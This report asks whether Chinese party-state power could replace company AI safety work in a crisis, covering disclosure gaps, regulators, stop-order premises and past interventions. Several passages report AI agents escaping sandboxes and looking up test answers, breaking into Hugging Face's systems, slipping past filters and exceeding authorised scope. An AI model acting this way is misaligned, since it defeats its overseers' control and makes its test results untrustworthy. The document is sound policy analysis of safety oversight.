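# Whether Chinese state control could substitute for company safety work in an AI crisis

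## Company safety work and state power over AI in China

Companies that build advanced AI models employ people to find out whether those models could cause severe harm, and to prevent it. Some companies do far more of this work than others, and Chinese developers publish less of it than the leading American ones. Chinese developers operate under a party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) that can halt, take over or redirect a private firm faster than most governments could. Some people infer that this power would keep a dangerous development in check even where a company's own safety team is small.

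The inference matters most in an AI crisis, when an AI system is causing, or is about to cause, harm on the scale of a major disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. However, a safety team can examine and change a model, while the government can give orders to the people who run it.

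### What a safety team does

Company safety work covers everything a developer's own staff do to find, reduce and respond to severe risks from its models. It usually starts with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help build a weapon or copy itself to other computers. Some are question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, while others give the model a long task and the tools to carry it out. In human uplift studies, researchers measure how much further people get with the model than with the tools they already have. Developers run such tests mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

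Safeguards keep a capable model from using or giving away a dangerous ability. Staff train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict access. They also monitor public services for suspicious queries. Zhang and colleagues credit this kind of monitoring with stopping automated scams, influence operations and malware campaigns that misused OpenAI's models. Staff also need to monitor the models that engineers run inside the company before release, since those models may have broad access to the firm's code and computers.

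Security staff protect the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Many Chinese firms release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A firm cannot take the weights back once it has released them.

When something goes wrong, incident responders restrict access to the model, look for the cause and inform the authorities. Alignment researchers work at an earlier stage, looking for training methods that make a model act as its operators intend and for ways to notice when it does not. Their work is most relevant to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

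A frontier safety policy ties these activities together by committing a developer in writing to take set precautions when its models reach set levels of dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, compares early policies. These schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development if the precautions fall short. Anthropic applied its policy when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds, so it strengthened the security of the weights and made the model harder to trick into unsafe answers. It took these precautions because it had decided beforehand what such an uncertain result would require.

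At least 12 companies worldwide had policies of this type by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The commitments are voluntary in most places, and companies can weaken them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines. Western practice, the usual standard of comparison, is therefore unsettled.

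### What Chinese developers publish

The most widely cited count comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that follows AI safety in China. In a July 2025 survey, it found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues cite the figure as evidence of a persistent gap between commitments and practice, but they do not state what counted as a risk evaluation. The definition could matter considerably, because a score for refusing offensive questions is much easier to produce than a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues also cite Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents and found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge dangerous-capability testing but have not adopted it systematically.

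A later and broader comparison supports the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had seven reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its July 2026 index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. All three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, and none had published a safety framework.

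The scores only partly follow national lines. The American company xAI scored 0.65, below two of the three Chinese firms, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some incident-response infrastructure, and Alibaba with disclosing more openly than its peers how far its models tend towards misaligned behaviour. The grades are based on public material and a survey that Z.ai alone among the Chinese companies answered, so a company that tests its models but keeps the results private will score much like one that does not test. ByteDance, one of China's largest developers, is not among the nine companies graded.

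The index's reviewers attributed the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to the regulatory environment, not to any safety leadership of their own, and described full deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI. This criticism is fair only if government guidance leaves the gravest risks uncovered, which at present it largely does. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that the country's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, still concentrated on current harms and not on emerging frontier risks.

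A good part of those standards concerns political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample test questions, written partly by a key body in the drafting process, that check whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. Chinese companies therefore employ people on "safety", in some cases perhaps many, but a team that meets these standards may not have checked whether its model could help an amateur make a pathogen.

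### The voluntary commitments

Chinese developers have made promises that go further than their publications. The first came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the commitments were meant to encourage companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities in advance and plan what they would do if they crossed them. Twenty companies signed, including three from China (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish their safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

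None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and neither had five of the other seventeen, according to the METR count that Zhang and colleagues rely on. Z.ai, at least, had still not published one when the Future of Life Institute closed its evidence in June 2026. Three companies are too few to support a general claim about Chinese firms.

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess the safety of models before releasing them, to keep testing throughout a model's life with alignment checks and red teaming (attacking the model to expose its weaknesses), and to repair vulnerabilities promptly. The China Media Project found that ten of the seventeen also contributed to the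 national standards described above, and so helped define what safety testing means in practice.

The commitments changed slightly in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. By then the China AI Safety and Development Association had taken them over. Leading Chinese institutions had launched the association at the French AI summit earlier that year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The new text asks signatories to assess more closely the risk that people will abuse AI systems in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed in December joined. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the change in content as marginal and reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The undertakings that Zhang and colleagues quote from the two Chinese texts name no threshold at which a company would have to stop, and in this respect they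 ask for less than the Seoul commitments did.

### Unpublished work and recent growth

Published work is an imperfect measure of what companies do. In 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek had run internal evaluations of "frontier risks". The tests reportedly covered self-replication and offensive hacking, and DeepSeek did not release the results. A single anonymous source cannot establish how thorough the tests were, but the account is a reason to treat three in thirteen as a count of companies that disclose their testing. The number that test may be higher.

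Some of the most detailed public work on catastrophic risk in China comes from outside the commercial developers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, and Concordia AI released a risk management framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The laboratory also published accompanying evaluation results. Developers can adopt the framework but are not bound by it. Concordia AI also runs its own monitoring platform for frontier models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Outside testers can examine a model once they have access to it, but they can see little of how a company uses its models internally before release.

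Company safety work has grown most clearly at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which made two separate changes in 2026 that are easy to confuse. In August it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. Despite the name, most of the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is sourcing, cleaning and quality control of training data, and the department grew out of an existing data team.

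The October change is more relevant to severe risks. Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, announced a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department whose head reports directly to the head of Seed. Its remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, according to *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* in the Singapore daily Lianhe Zaobao. The department absorbed the existing Responsible AI team and part of the chat-model team. Until then, most Chinese developers had placed safety and alignment within general corporate compliance, and Seed was reportedly the first Chinese frontier laboratory to give the work its own department.

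Seed plans to hire ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and intends to seek independent testing, according to the company recruitment post cited in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed has also promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. If ByteDance keeps that promise, the team will have far more computing power than ten hires would suggest. However, ByteDance stated these plans while trying to recruit, and none of the reports describes a completed evaluation.

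Concordia AI recorded smaller signs of safety work elsewhere: a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model in September 2026, and new limits in October on offensive cyber use of Kimi, the model family of the Beijing company Moonshot. The 2025 disclosure figures may therefore understate the safety work Chinese developers were doing by the end of 2026, although no later count on the same basis shows by how much.

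### The state bodies

Several party and government bodies share authority over these companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the leadership has alternated between control and growth since it began paying close attention to AI in 2017, depending on how it judged China's technology and economy. The same body may therefore press a company to be careful one year and to expand the next.

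- The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior party leaders, sets the overall direction. At its study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reads the session as a strong signal of closer attention from the top to both AI development and safety.
- The State Council is China's cabinet. It directs the ministries, issues national plans and prepares legislation. It has repeatedly indicated that a law on AI is in preparation, but the legislative plans of 2025 suggested no hurry, in Concordia AI's reading.
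- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. It also runs the filing regime, which requires providers of public-facing generative AI services to undergo an assessment and register before launch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), plays a central part in standards, safety evaluations and the company commitments, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains.
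- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers research policy.
- The Ministry of Commerce controls foreign trade. On 16 October 2026 it and the science ministry jointly proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that the draft would ban the export of AI with strong abilities to write malicious code, escape from test environments or replicate itself.
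- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical documents that regulators and companies use. Its AI Safety Governance Framework names loss of control and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the risks of AI, but the framework is not binding. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhou Bowen, chairs the committee's working group on AI safety, and his deputies include officials from CAICT and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

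## The argument that state power can replace company safety work

People who expect these bodies to make up for limited company safety work usually begin with the party's wish to stay in power. They argue that an AI system outside human control would be a rival to any government, and that the Chinese party-state does not tolerate rivals.

The bluntest version of the argument, common in online discussion of AI risk, is that Chinese authorities may close a company or jail its managers without waiting for a rule, whereas American authorities let a company carry on until a rule forbids what it is doing. People who argue this way add that the Communist Party needs the profits less, so it should find it easier to give up a dangerous project. Some of them do not trust the party's own aims but still expect it to restrain companies.

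In 2023, Elon Musk said he had warned senior Chinese officials that a "digital superintelligence" could take over the country, as Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country*. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, retold the story a year later. He argued that China has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, according to Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He also predicted that the United States and China would both step in with safety standards, as Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* records. These forecasts about governments do not show that a company can do without its own safety staff, and Tegmark's institute grades companies on their safety work.

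In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, DMMF asked why so many people assume that China would build AGI if Western companies stopped. One participant replied that China might be "a better steward of our global safety" than the United States, at least in AI. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, answered that Beijing had sacrificed nothing by showing restraint, because Chinese developers were too far behind to have anything to give up. They are much closer to the frontier now, so restraint would be better evidence of good stewardship than it was then.

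Press reports describe the party-state acting when it feels threatened. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI* (2024) recounts how regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, and forced it to restructure. It suggests that Beijing's hands-off approach to AI could also change. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, describes tough rules meant to keep chatbots from misbehaving. In these cases, however, the threats were a private company's power and what chatbots might tell the public. Officials did not need to judge whether a model could build a weapon or evade its operators.

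### The fuller versions

The most detailed case comes from *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast that its American host, Nathan Labenz, recorded after two weeks in China in July 2026. He wants to rebut the claim that China will never slow down, which is common in American debates. His main precedent is from 2023, when, as he understands it, the government kept Chinese companies from launching their chatbots for about six months while it wrote standards, and the companies lost revenue and prestige. He says regulators and companies are in contact every week and sometimes every day. He also reports that the government believes it can "put the genie back in the bottle" even after a company has released a model's weights.

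Labenz himself points out several weaknesses in this evidence. He suspects that worries about political content contributed to the 2023 delay, and notes that less was at stake in the AI race then. Delays to recent releases have been much shorter. He agreed not to name the people he spoke to, so outsiders cannot check their accounts.

He guesses that the Chinese signatories never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul because companies and officials may see setting standards as the government's job. A company that published its own framework might then seem to overstep. If he is right, the state's role is one reason company safety work is thin, and companies may wait for official standards on severe risks before doing much about them.

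Sihao Huang, then a technology and security policy fellow at the American research organisation RAND, was more cautious in a mid-2024 interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. When the interviewer raised the view that the government's desire for control would slow Chinese AI down, Huang agreed that China regulated AI more than the United States did, but warned against taking "this meme too far". The regulator had dropped some of its most burdensome draft rules after companies objected. The remaining rules applied to models offered to the public, and companies could still train what they liked in their own laboratories.

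Huang nevertheless gave one of the better reasons to expect the party to care about severe risks. He said that safety disasters damage the legitimacy of authoritarian governments, citing Chernobyl and the outbreak of Covid-19. He thought the apparatus built to control information would be very powerful if Beijing used it for AI safety.

Few of these people claim that state power makes company safety work unnecessary. The argument for substitution combines the motive that Musk and Tegmark offer, the precedents of Ant Group and the 2023 delay, and Labenz's description of regulators in close contact with developers.

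### Six premises

In its strongest form, the argument is that the party is more powerful than any AI company and has more to lose from a failure. A company's managers, under pressure from investors and competitors, may take risks with a model they do not fully understand. The party could lose its rule if those risks end badly. It already deals with every large developer and can punish any of them severely. On this view, a small safety team is acceptable because the party will step in when necessary.

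For this to hold in an AI crisis, six things have to be true:

1. The state can halt a company. Its order has to reach whoever controls the training run, the copies in use inside the firm and the public service, and those people have to obey in time.
2. The state can recognise the danger. Officials, or testers they trust, have to tell a dangerous model from one that is merely impressive. Labenz understands that provincial reviewers often work through an API key, a credential that lets them send queries to a model. With it they can test the model's answers, but they cannot watch how the company trains the model or uses it internally.
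3. The warning reaches people who can decide. Somebody has to notice a problem, report it and persuade a superior, and each person along the way may have reasons to wait.
4. Those people choose to stop. Of the leadership's two moods, growth tends to win when it feels technologically vulnerable, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), and a crisis could well come in the middle of a close race.
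5. If they take a laboratory over, they use it more safely. Officials may decide that a model is too dangerous for a private company but too valuable to give up. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, a 2025 forum essay, allows that state control could reduce racing between Chinese developers and leave more room for safety work. It rates the effect as relatively weak, and adds that centralisation creates problems of its own.
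6. Stopping is enough to contain the harm. An order to switch off a service does not recall weights that other people have downloaded, or undo an attack already under way.

The fifth premise applies only if the state takes the laboratory over. An ordinary stop order depends on the other five.

### Substitute or complement

State power could be a substitute for company safety work, doing the same job when that work is missing, or a complement that works well only when companies have done it. The difference is large. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either check would work.

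Suppose the state's check and the company's check each work in half of all crises, independently of each other. If either check alone is enough to stop a crisis, both must fail for it to continue. That happens in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, so the success rate is 75%. If both checks have to work, the success rate is only 25%. The table also shows what happens when company safety work is much weaker.

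| Chance that the company's check works | Success if either check is enough | Success if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 55% | 5% |

In the first case, a more effective state could compensate for thin company safety work. Raising the state's own success rate from 50% to about 72% would bring the overall success rate back to 75%. In the second case, no improvement in the state could make up the loss. Even if the state never failed, the overall success rate would be only 10%, because success would still depend on a company check that rarely works.

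Whether state power can replace company safety work depends largely on how officials learn of a danger. If they run their own tests and can see inside the company, they may catch what its staff miss. If they rely on staff to tell them, they will have little to act on when the company lacks a capable safety team. Officials may also depend on staff only in part. In a hypothetical case, the state stops the danger half the time when company staff raise the alarm and one time in five when they do not. Its overall success rate is then 35% if staff raise the alarm in half of all crises, and 23% if they raise it in a tenth. The state can still stop some dangers without a warning from staff, but not enough to fully replace the company's safety work.

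The assumption that the two checks fail independently is also optimistic. Huang pointed out that the Chinese government invests in AI systems, buys them and provides computing power for them. A company and its regulator could therefore overlook the same warning because both hope to catch up with the United States. If each check works half the time but they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works falls from 75% to 50%, the same as with a single check.

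The state's own check also depends on every premise behind a stop order holding, so a person can find each of the five premises likely and still have reason to doubt the argument's conclusion. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). To raise that to 75%, each premise would need about a 94% chance of holding.

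Correlation between the premises changes this figure. If all five always held or failed together, the chain would hold in 80% of cases. If their failures never coincided, each would fail in a different fifth of cases and the chain would never hold. Positive correlation therefore helps the argument on average, but it may not help in the crises that matter most. Suppose half of all crises come in calm periods, when each premise has a 95% chance of holding, and half come during an intense race, when each has a 65% chance. The average for each premise is still 80%, and the chain now holds in about 44% of cases, but that combines 77% of the calm crises with only 12% of those during a race.

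Some features of a crisis would make one premise more likely to hold and another less likely. A model with startling abilities is easier to recognise as dangerous, which makes the second premise more likely, but leaders may be less willing to give it up, which makes the fourth less likely. Confidence in one premise therefore doesn't justify confidence in the others.

### Four test cases

How much each premise matters also depends on the emergency. Four cases illustrate this because they differ in who can see the problem and who holds the model.

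In the first case, a Chinese company's public chatbot or agent helps users cause mass harm, for example by making a pathogen or attacking a power grid. This is the most favourable case for the state, because the CAC has the service on its registry and knows whom to call, and the company can shut it down. The difficulty is finding the dangerous use among many ordinary queries, which the company's own monitoring staff normally do.

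In the second case, an agent misbehaves inside a company and nobody outside sees it. The developer gives an unreleased model access to its code and computers, and the model begins to evade restrictions or copy itself. There are no customers to complain, and the rules Huang described do not cover models at this stage. Chinese models are capable of minor versions of this behaviour. *Virtual Fireside*, a newsletter article on Chinese AI, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and looked up the answers to its test on the code-sharing site GitHub. The article attributes this escape, and those of several American models, to badly configured test environments.

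In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Labenz suspects that a Chinese company would face heavier consequences for a similar breach than OpenAI has so far, though he says he cannot prove it. The prospect of punishment might make companies more careful, but it might also make them slower to report an incident. The state would still have to learn of a problem before it could stop it.

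In the third case, a company releases a model with open weights, thousands of people download it, and months later somebody finds that a small modification gives it a severe capability. Labenz thinks the authorities could do a good deal about this inside China by telling cloud companies not to run the model, removing it from Chinese websites and perhaps tracing unregistered operators through their electricity use. He calls the rest of the world a blind spot in Chinese thinking, because no other government has the same reach and the release would be permanent abroad even if Beijing could reverse it at home. The sixth premise may therefore hold for harms confined to China but fail for those that spread beyond it, such as a pandemic.

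In the last case, a government body, or a laboratory under its direction, secretly trains a dangerous model. The state's power over private firms is of little use here, because the organisation that would have to stop the project is also running or protecting it. Officials may even believe they have the model under control. The fifth premise matters most in this case, as does whether people inside a secret programme can report bad news to their superiors.

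### What the state would have to match

The argument succeeds if state control works at least as well as the company safety work it would replace, and that work has a mixed record.

Labenz argues that most of the American lead over Chinese developers in safety comes from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, but he cites two outside sources for the ranking. Concordia AI's monitoring platform scores 47 frontier models on capability and safety. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI tests how easily people can trick models out of their restrictions, and also finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's hardest to break. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are easier to break, and the Chinese models are easier still, so some gap remains even against the weaker American firms. Disclosure in China has meanwhile improved a little. Labenz counts five companies out of ten that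 publish safety evaluations, though not for every release.

The leading companies have also loosened their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Such a commitment is weakest in a close race, which is also when the fourth premise looks doubtful for Beijing.

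Yet both companies paused some of their work later in the year. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did so even though it had breached no pledge by continuing the work.

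OpenAI went further in September, announcing that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved access to tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training slipped past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead connects it with incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

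New promises followed the pauses. In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. On 29 September six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce.

The Chinese state has less to match if it is compared with this record rather than with the companies' original policies. The American companies acted after incidents had happened and decided for themselves how much to pause and when to resume. A government that could halt a training run promptly and keep it halted might do better, but it would need to know what to halt. OpenAI's staff found out that their agents had bypassed a filter or exceeded their authority by running and testing them. An official outside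 the company would have had to learn this from someone else.

In an illustrative example, an American company's check works half the time and its government's check works a tenth of the time, while in China the two figures are reversed. If either check is enough, both countries succeed in 55% of crises, so the Chinese state fully makes up for the weaker company check. If both checks must work, each country succeeds in 5%. Even when either check is enough, a Chinese company that raised its own check's success rate from 10% to 50% would raise the country's total to 75%.

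## The state's power to halt a company

A stop order is any official instruction, formal or informal, to stop training a model, using it inside the company, releasing its weights or offering it to the public. These activities involve different people and machines, and Chinese law covers some of them much better than others. The authorities can close almost any private company, but they may not be able to stop a particular training run at short notice.

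### What the AI rules cover

Public services are the easiest for the state to halt. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators warn a provider, circulate criticism of it or give it a deadline to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, regulators order it to suspend the service. An AI crisis would surely count as serious, so they would not have to wait for a deadline to pass.

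The draft rules also provided for fines and for terminating a service, but the final version left both out, according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Their removal probably matters little in an emergency, because a suspension can last until officials are satisfied.

The Measures do not mention publishing model weights. A company that posts a model for download on a foreign website is not clearly providing a service to the mainland public. To prevent a release, officials would probably have to rely on an informal instruction, or on the export controls proposed in October 2026 if those take effect. Either way, they would have to act before the company published.

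Article 2 of the Measures exempts training and internal use, as Huang noted. Article 19 obliges providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help, but the inspections it describes are of public services. A developer would have to answer questions about the chatbot it already sells, but it has no clear duty under these rules to let inspectors examine an unreleased successor that its engineers are using internally, as in the second of the four test cases.

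Broader laws fill part of this gap. The Cybersecurity Law applies to network operators, a category broad enough to include a developer that has not launched anything. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), a new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power. National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) reports that the amendment also calls for better ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and security oversight. These provisions are statements of principle and do not specify when a developer must stop training.

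The amendment also raised the fines for neglecting cybersecurity duties. An ordinary network operator now faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave, twenty times the old maximum. Operators of critical infrastructure face up to 10 million yuan. Both sums are small for a large AI company. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for antitrust violations, nearly 10,000 times the new maximum for an ordinary operator.

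The Data Security Law of 2021 may offer a better legal basis for halting a training run. It provides for a national security review of data processing that affects or may affect national security, and the review's decision is final. Training a model involves processing large amounts of data, so officials could plausibly use such a review to stop it. There is no public record that they have done so.

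### Pressure without a specific rule

Chinese officials do not need a perfect legal basis for most of what they ask of companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists other means they can use, including party channels, administrative guidance, public procurement and the allocation of computing power. It argues that a government with so many ways to steer a lab seldom needs to seize it.

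Control of computing power would be the most direct way to stop training. The same article cites language in China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan on the national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. If that system comes to cover the clusters that frontier developers use, officials could tell a data centre to stop a developer's jobs without asking the developer. For now, many large companies own their data centres, so an order would have to go through their staff.

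Officials can also cut the electricity, since state-owned companies run the grid. In June 2021, Sichuan's provincial authorities ordered power companies to disconnect Bitcoin mines, which, like AI data centers, are warehouses full of computers. Large mines shut down or moved abroad within weeks, although some miners later restarted in secret. A frontier training run would be harder to restart in secret because it needs many advanced chips in one place, but running a finished model takes far fewer. A power cut also stops everything else in the building and leaves saved copies of the model intact.

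The party and government can reach the people who run a laboratory. Singer and Sheehan recount that state entities acquired seats on some company boards during the 2020–22 crackdown on technology companies, and that the state has supervised DeepSeek much more closely since its success in early 2025. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. These measures protect a national asset from foreigners and do not check whether DeepSeek's models are safe. But officials who already control whom a company's leaders may meet could presumably reach those leaders within hours.

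Exit bans and detention are the harshest forms of personal pressure. Quartz (2026) reports that the authorities made two founders of the AI agent company Manus appear before officials in Beijing in March 2026 and have since barred them from travelling abroad. The formal order against their company followed in April. Detaining someone does not by itself shut anything down. Bao Fan, the founder of the investment bank China Renaissance, disappeared in February 2023. The bank announced that he was assisting an investigation and carried on without him. Detaining the engineers who operate a dangerous model could even delay a shutdown, since they are the people who know how to carry it out.

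### Past interventions

The cases people cite to show that Beijing acts decisively differ considerably in speed. The intervals below are approximate, because officials rarely explain their timing and had sometimes complained about a company for months before acting.

| Intervention | What prompted it | Official action | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group's share listing | Jack Ma's speech criticising regulators, 24 October 2020 | Shanghai's stock exchange suspended the listing, 3 November 2020 | 10 days |
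| Didi | New York listing, 30 June 2021 | The CAC announced a review on 2 July and ordered the app out of app stores on 4 July | 2 to 4 days |
| Private tutoring | Xi Jinping's public criticism, March 2021 | Party and government banned profit-making in core school subjects, July 2021 | More than 4 months |
| Meta's purchase of Manus | Announcement of the deal, December 2025 | The state planning agency ordered its reversal, 27 April 2026 | About 4 months |
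| OpenClaw in state bodies | Surge in use, early 2026 | Notices to agencies and state companies, March 2026 | Probably weeks |
| Human-like AI services | Gradual growth in use | The CAC and four other agencies issued rules on 10 April 2026, in force from 15 July | No single trigger; 96 days from issue to effect |

The two fastest interventions left the businesses running. Ant Group lost its listing two days before trading was due to begin, but its payment app, Alipay, went on serving customers. Didi, the ride-hailing company, could not register new users, and app stores removed its app, but people who already had it could still book a car. The restrictions on Didi lasted about 18 months, until January 2023, so the authorities can evidently keep an order in force for that long. Regulators were worried about Ant's lending and Didi's data, but the triggers were share sales, which Ant was about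 to hold and Didi had just held. Both sales were public, so regulators did not have to discover them.

The tutoring ban went much further and destroyed most of a profitable industry. Singer and Sheehan cite it as evidence that the government would accept the loss of businesses worth tens of billions of dollars. The ban addressed the cost and pressure that tutoring placed on families, a harm familiar to parents across China. Even so, some tutors kept working privately.

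Regulators twice stopped approving new video games, for about nine months in 2018 and again from July 2021 to April 2022. Both freezes came amid official concern about children's eyesight and addiction, and the first coincided with a reorganisation of the responsible agencies. Regulators withheld licences for new games, so they did not have to order any particular company to stop. Existing games stayed on sale. The CAC could hold back new chatbots in the same way by not accepting filings, much as Labenz describes for 2023. Such a freeze would not affect models that a company was already running or had never meant to release.

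The three interventions of 2026 concern AI itself. OpenClaw is an AI agent with broad access to the files and messages on a user's computer. An Austrian programmer launched it in November 2025, and it soon became a craze in China. In March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing it on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices banned it outright, while others only required prior approval. Several recipients had to report existing installations so that security staff could check and possibly remove them.

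Of these cases, OpenClaw comes closest to involving a technical danger. Security experts had warned that an agent is easy to exploit if it can read private data, communicate externally and take in untrusted content, and one user reported that OpenClaw had sent hundreds of unwanted messages. Officials were responding to public warnings. They restricted only who could use the tool, and Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax continued to offer their own versions.

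In July, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the AI personas that users had created in their apps Doubao and Qwen, after giving them roughly ten days' notice. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Qwen had about 166 million. Tencent had already withdrawn a similar feature on 30 June. China's new rules apply to services that simulate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that the rules bar providers from encouraging emotional dependence.

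No official is reported to have ordered these shutdowns. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, both companies cited uncertainty about the rules. They seem to have chosen the safest reading. This lends some support to the first premise, since large companies gave up a popular feature in anticipation of what regulators might want. But smaller apps kept running, and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to another of its own apps, Maoxiang, which is built for chatting with personas. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026) adds that the rules exempt workplace and productivity agents, which are more likely to have access to a company's code and computers.

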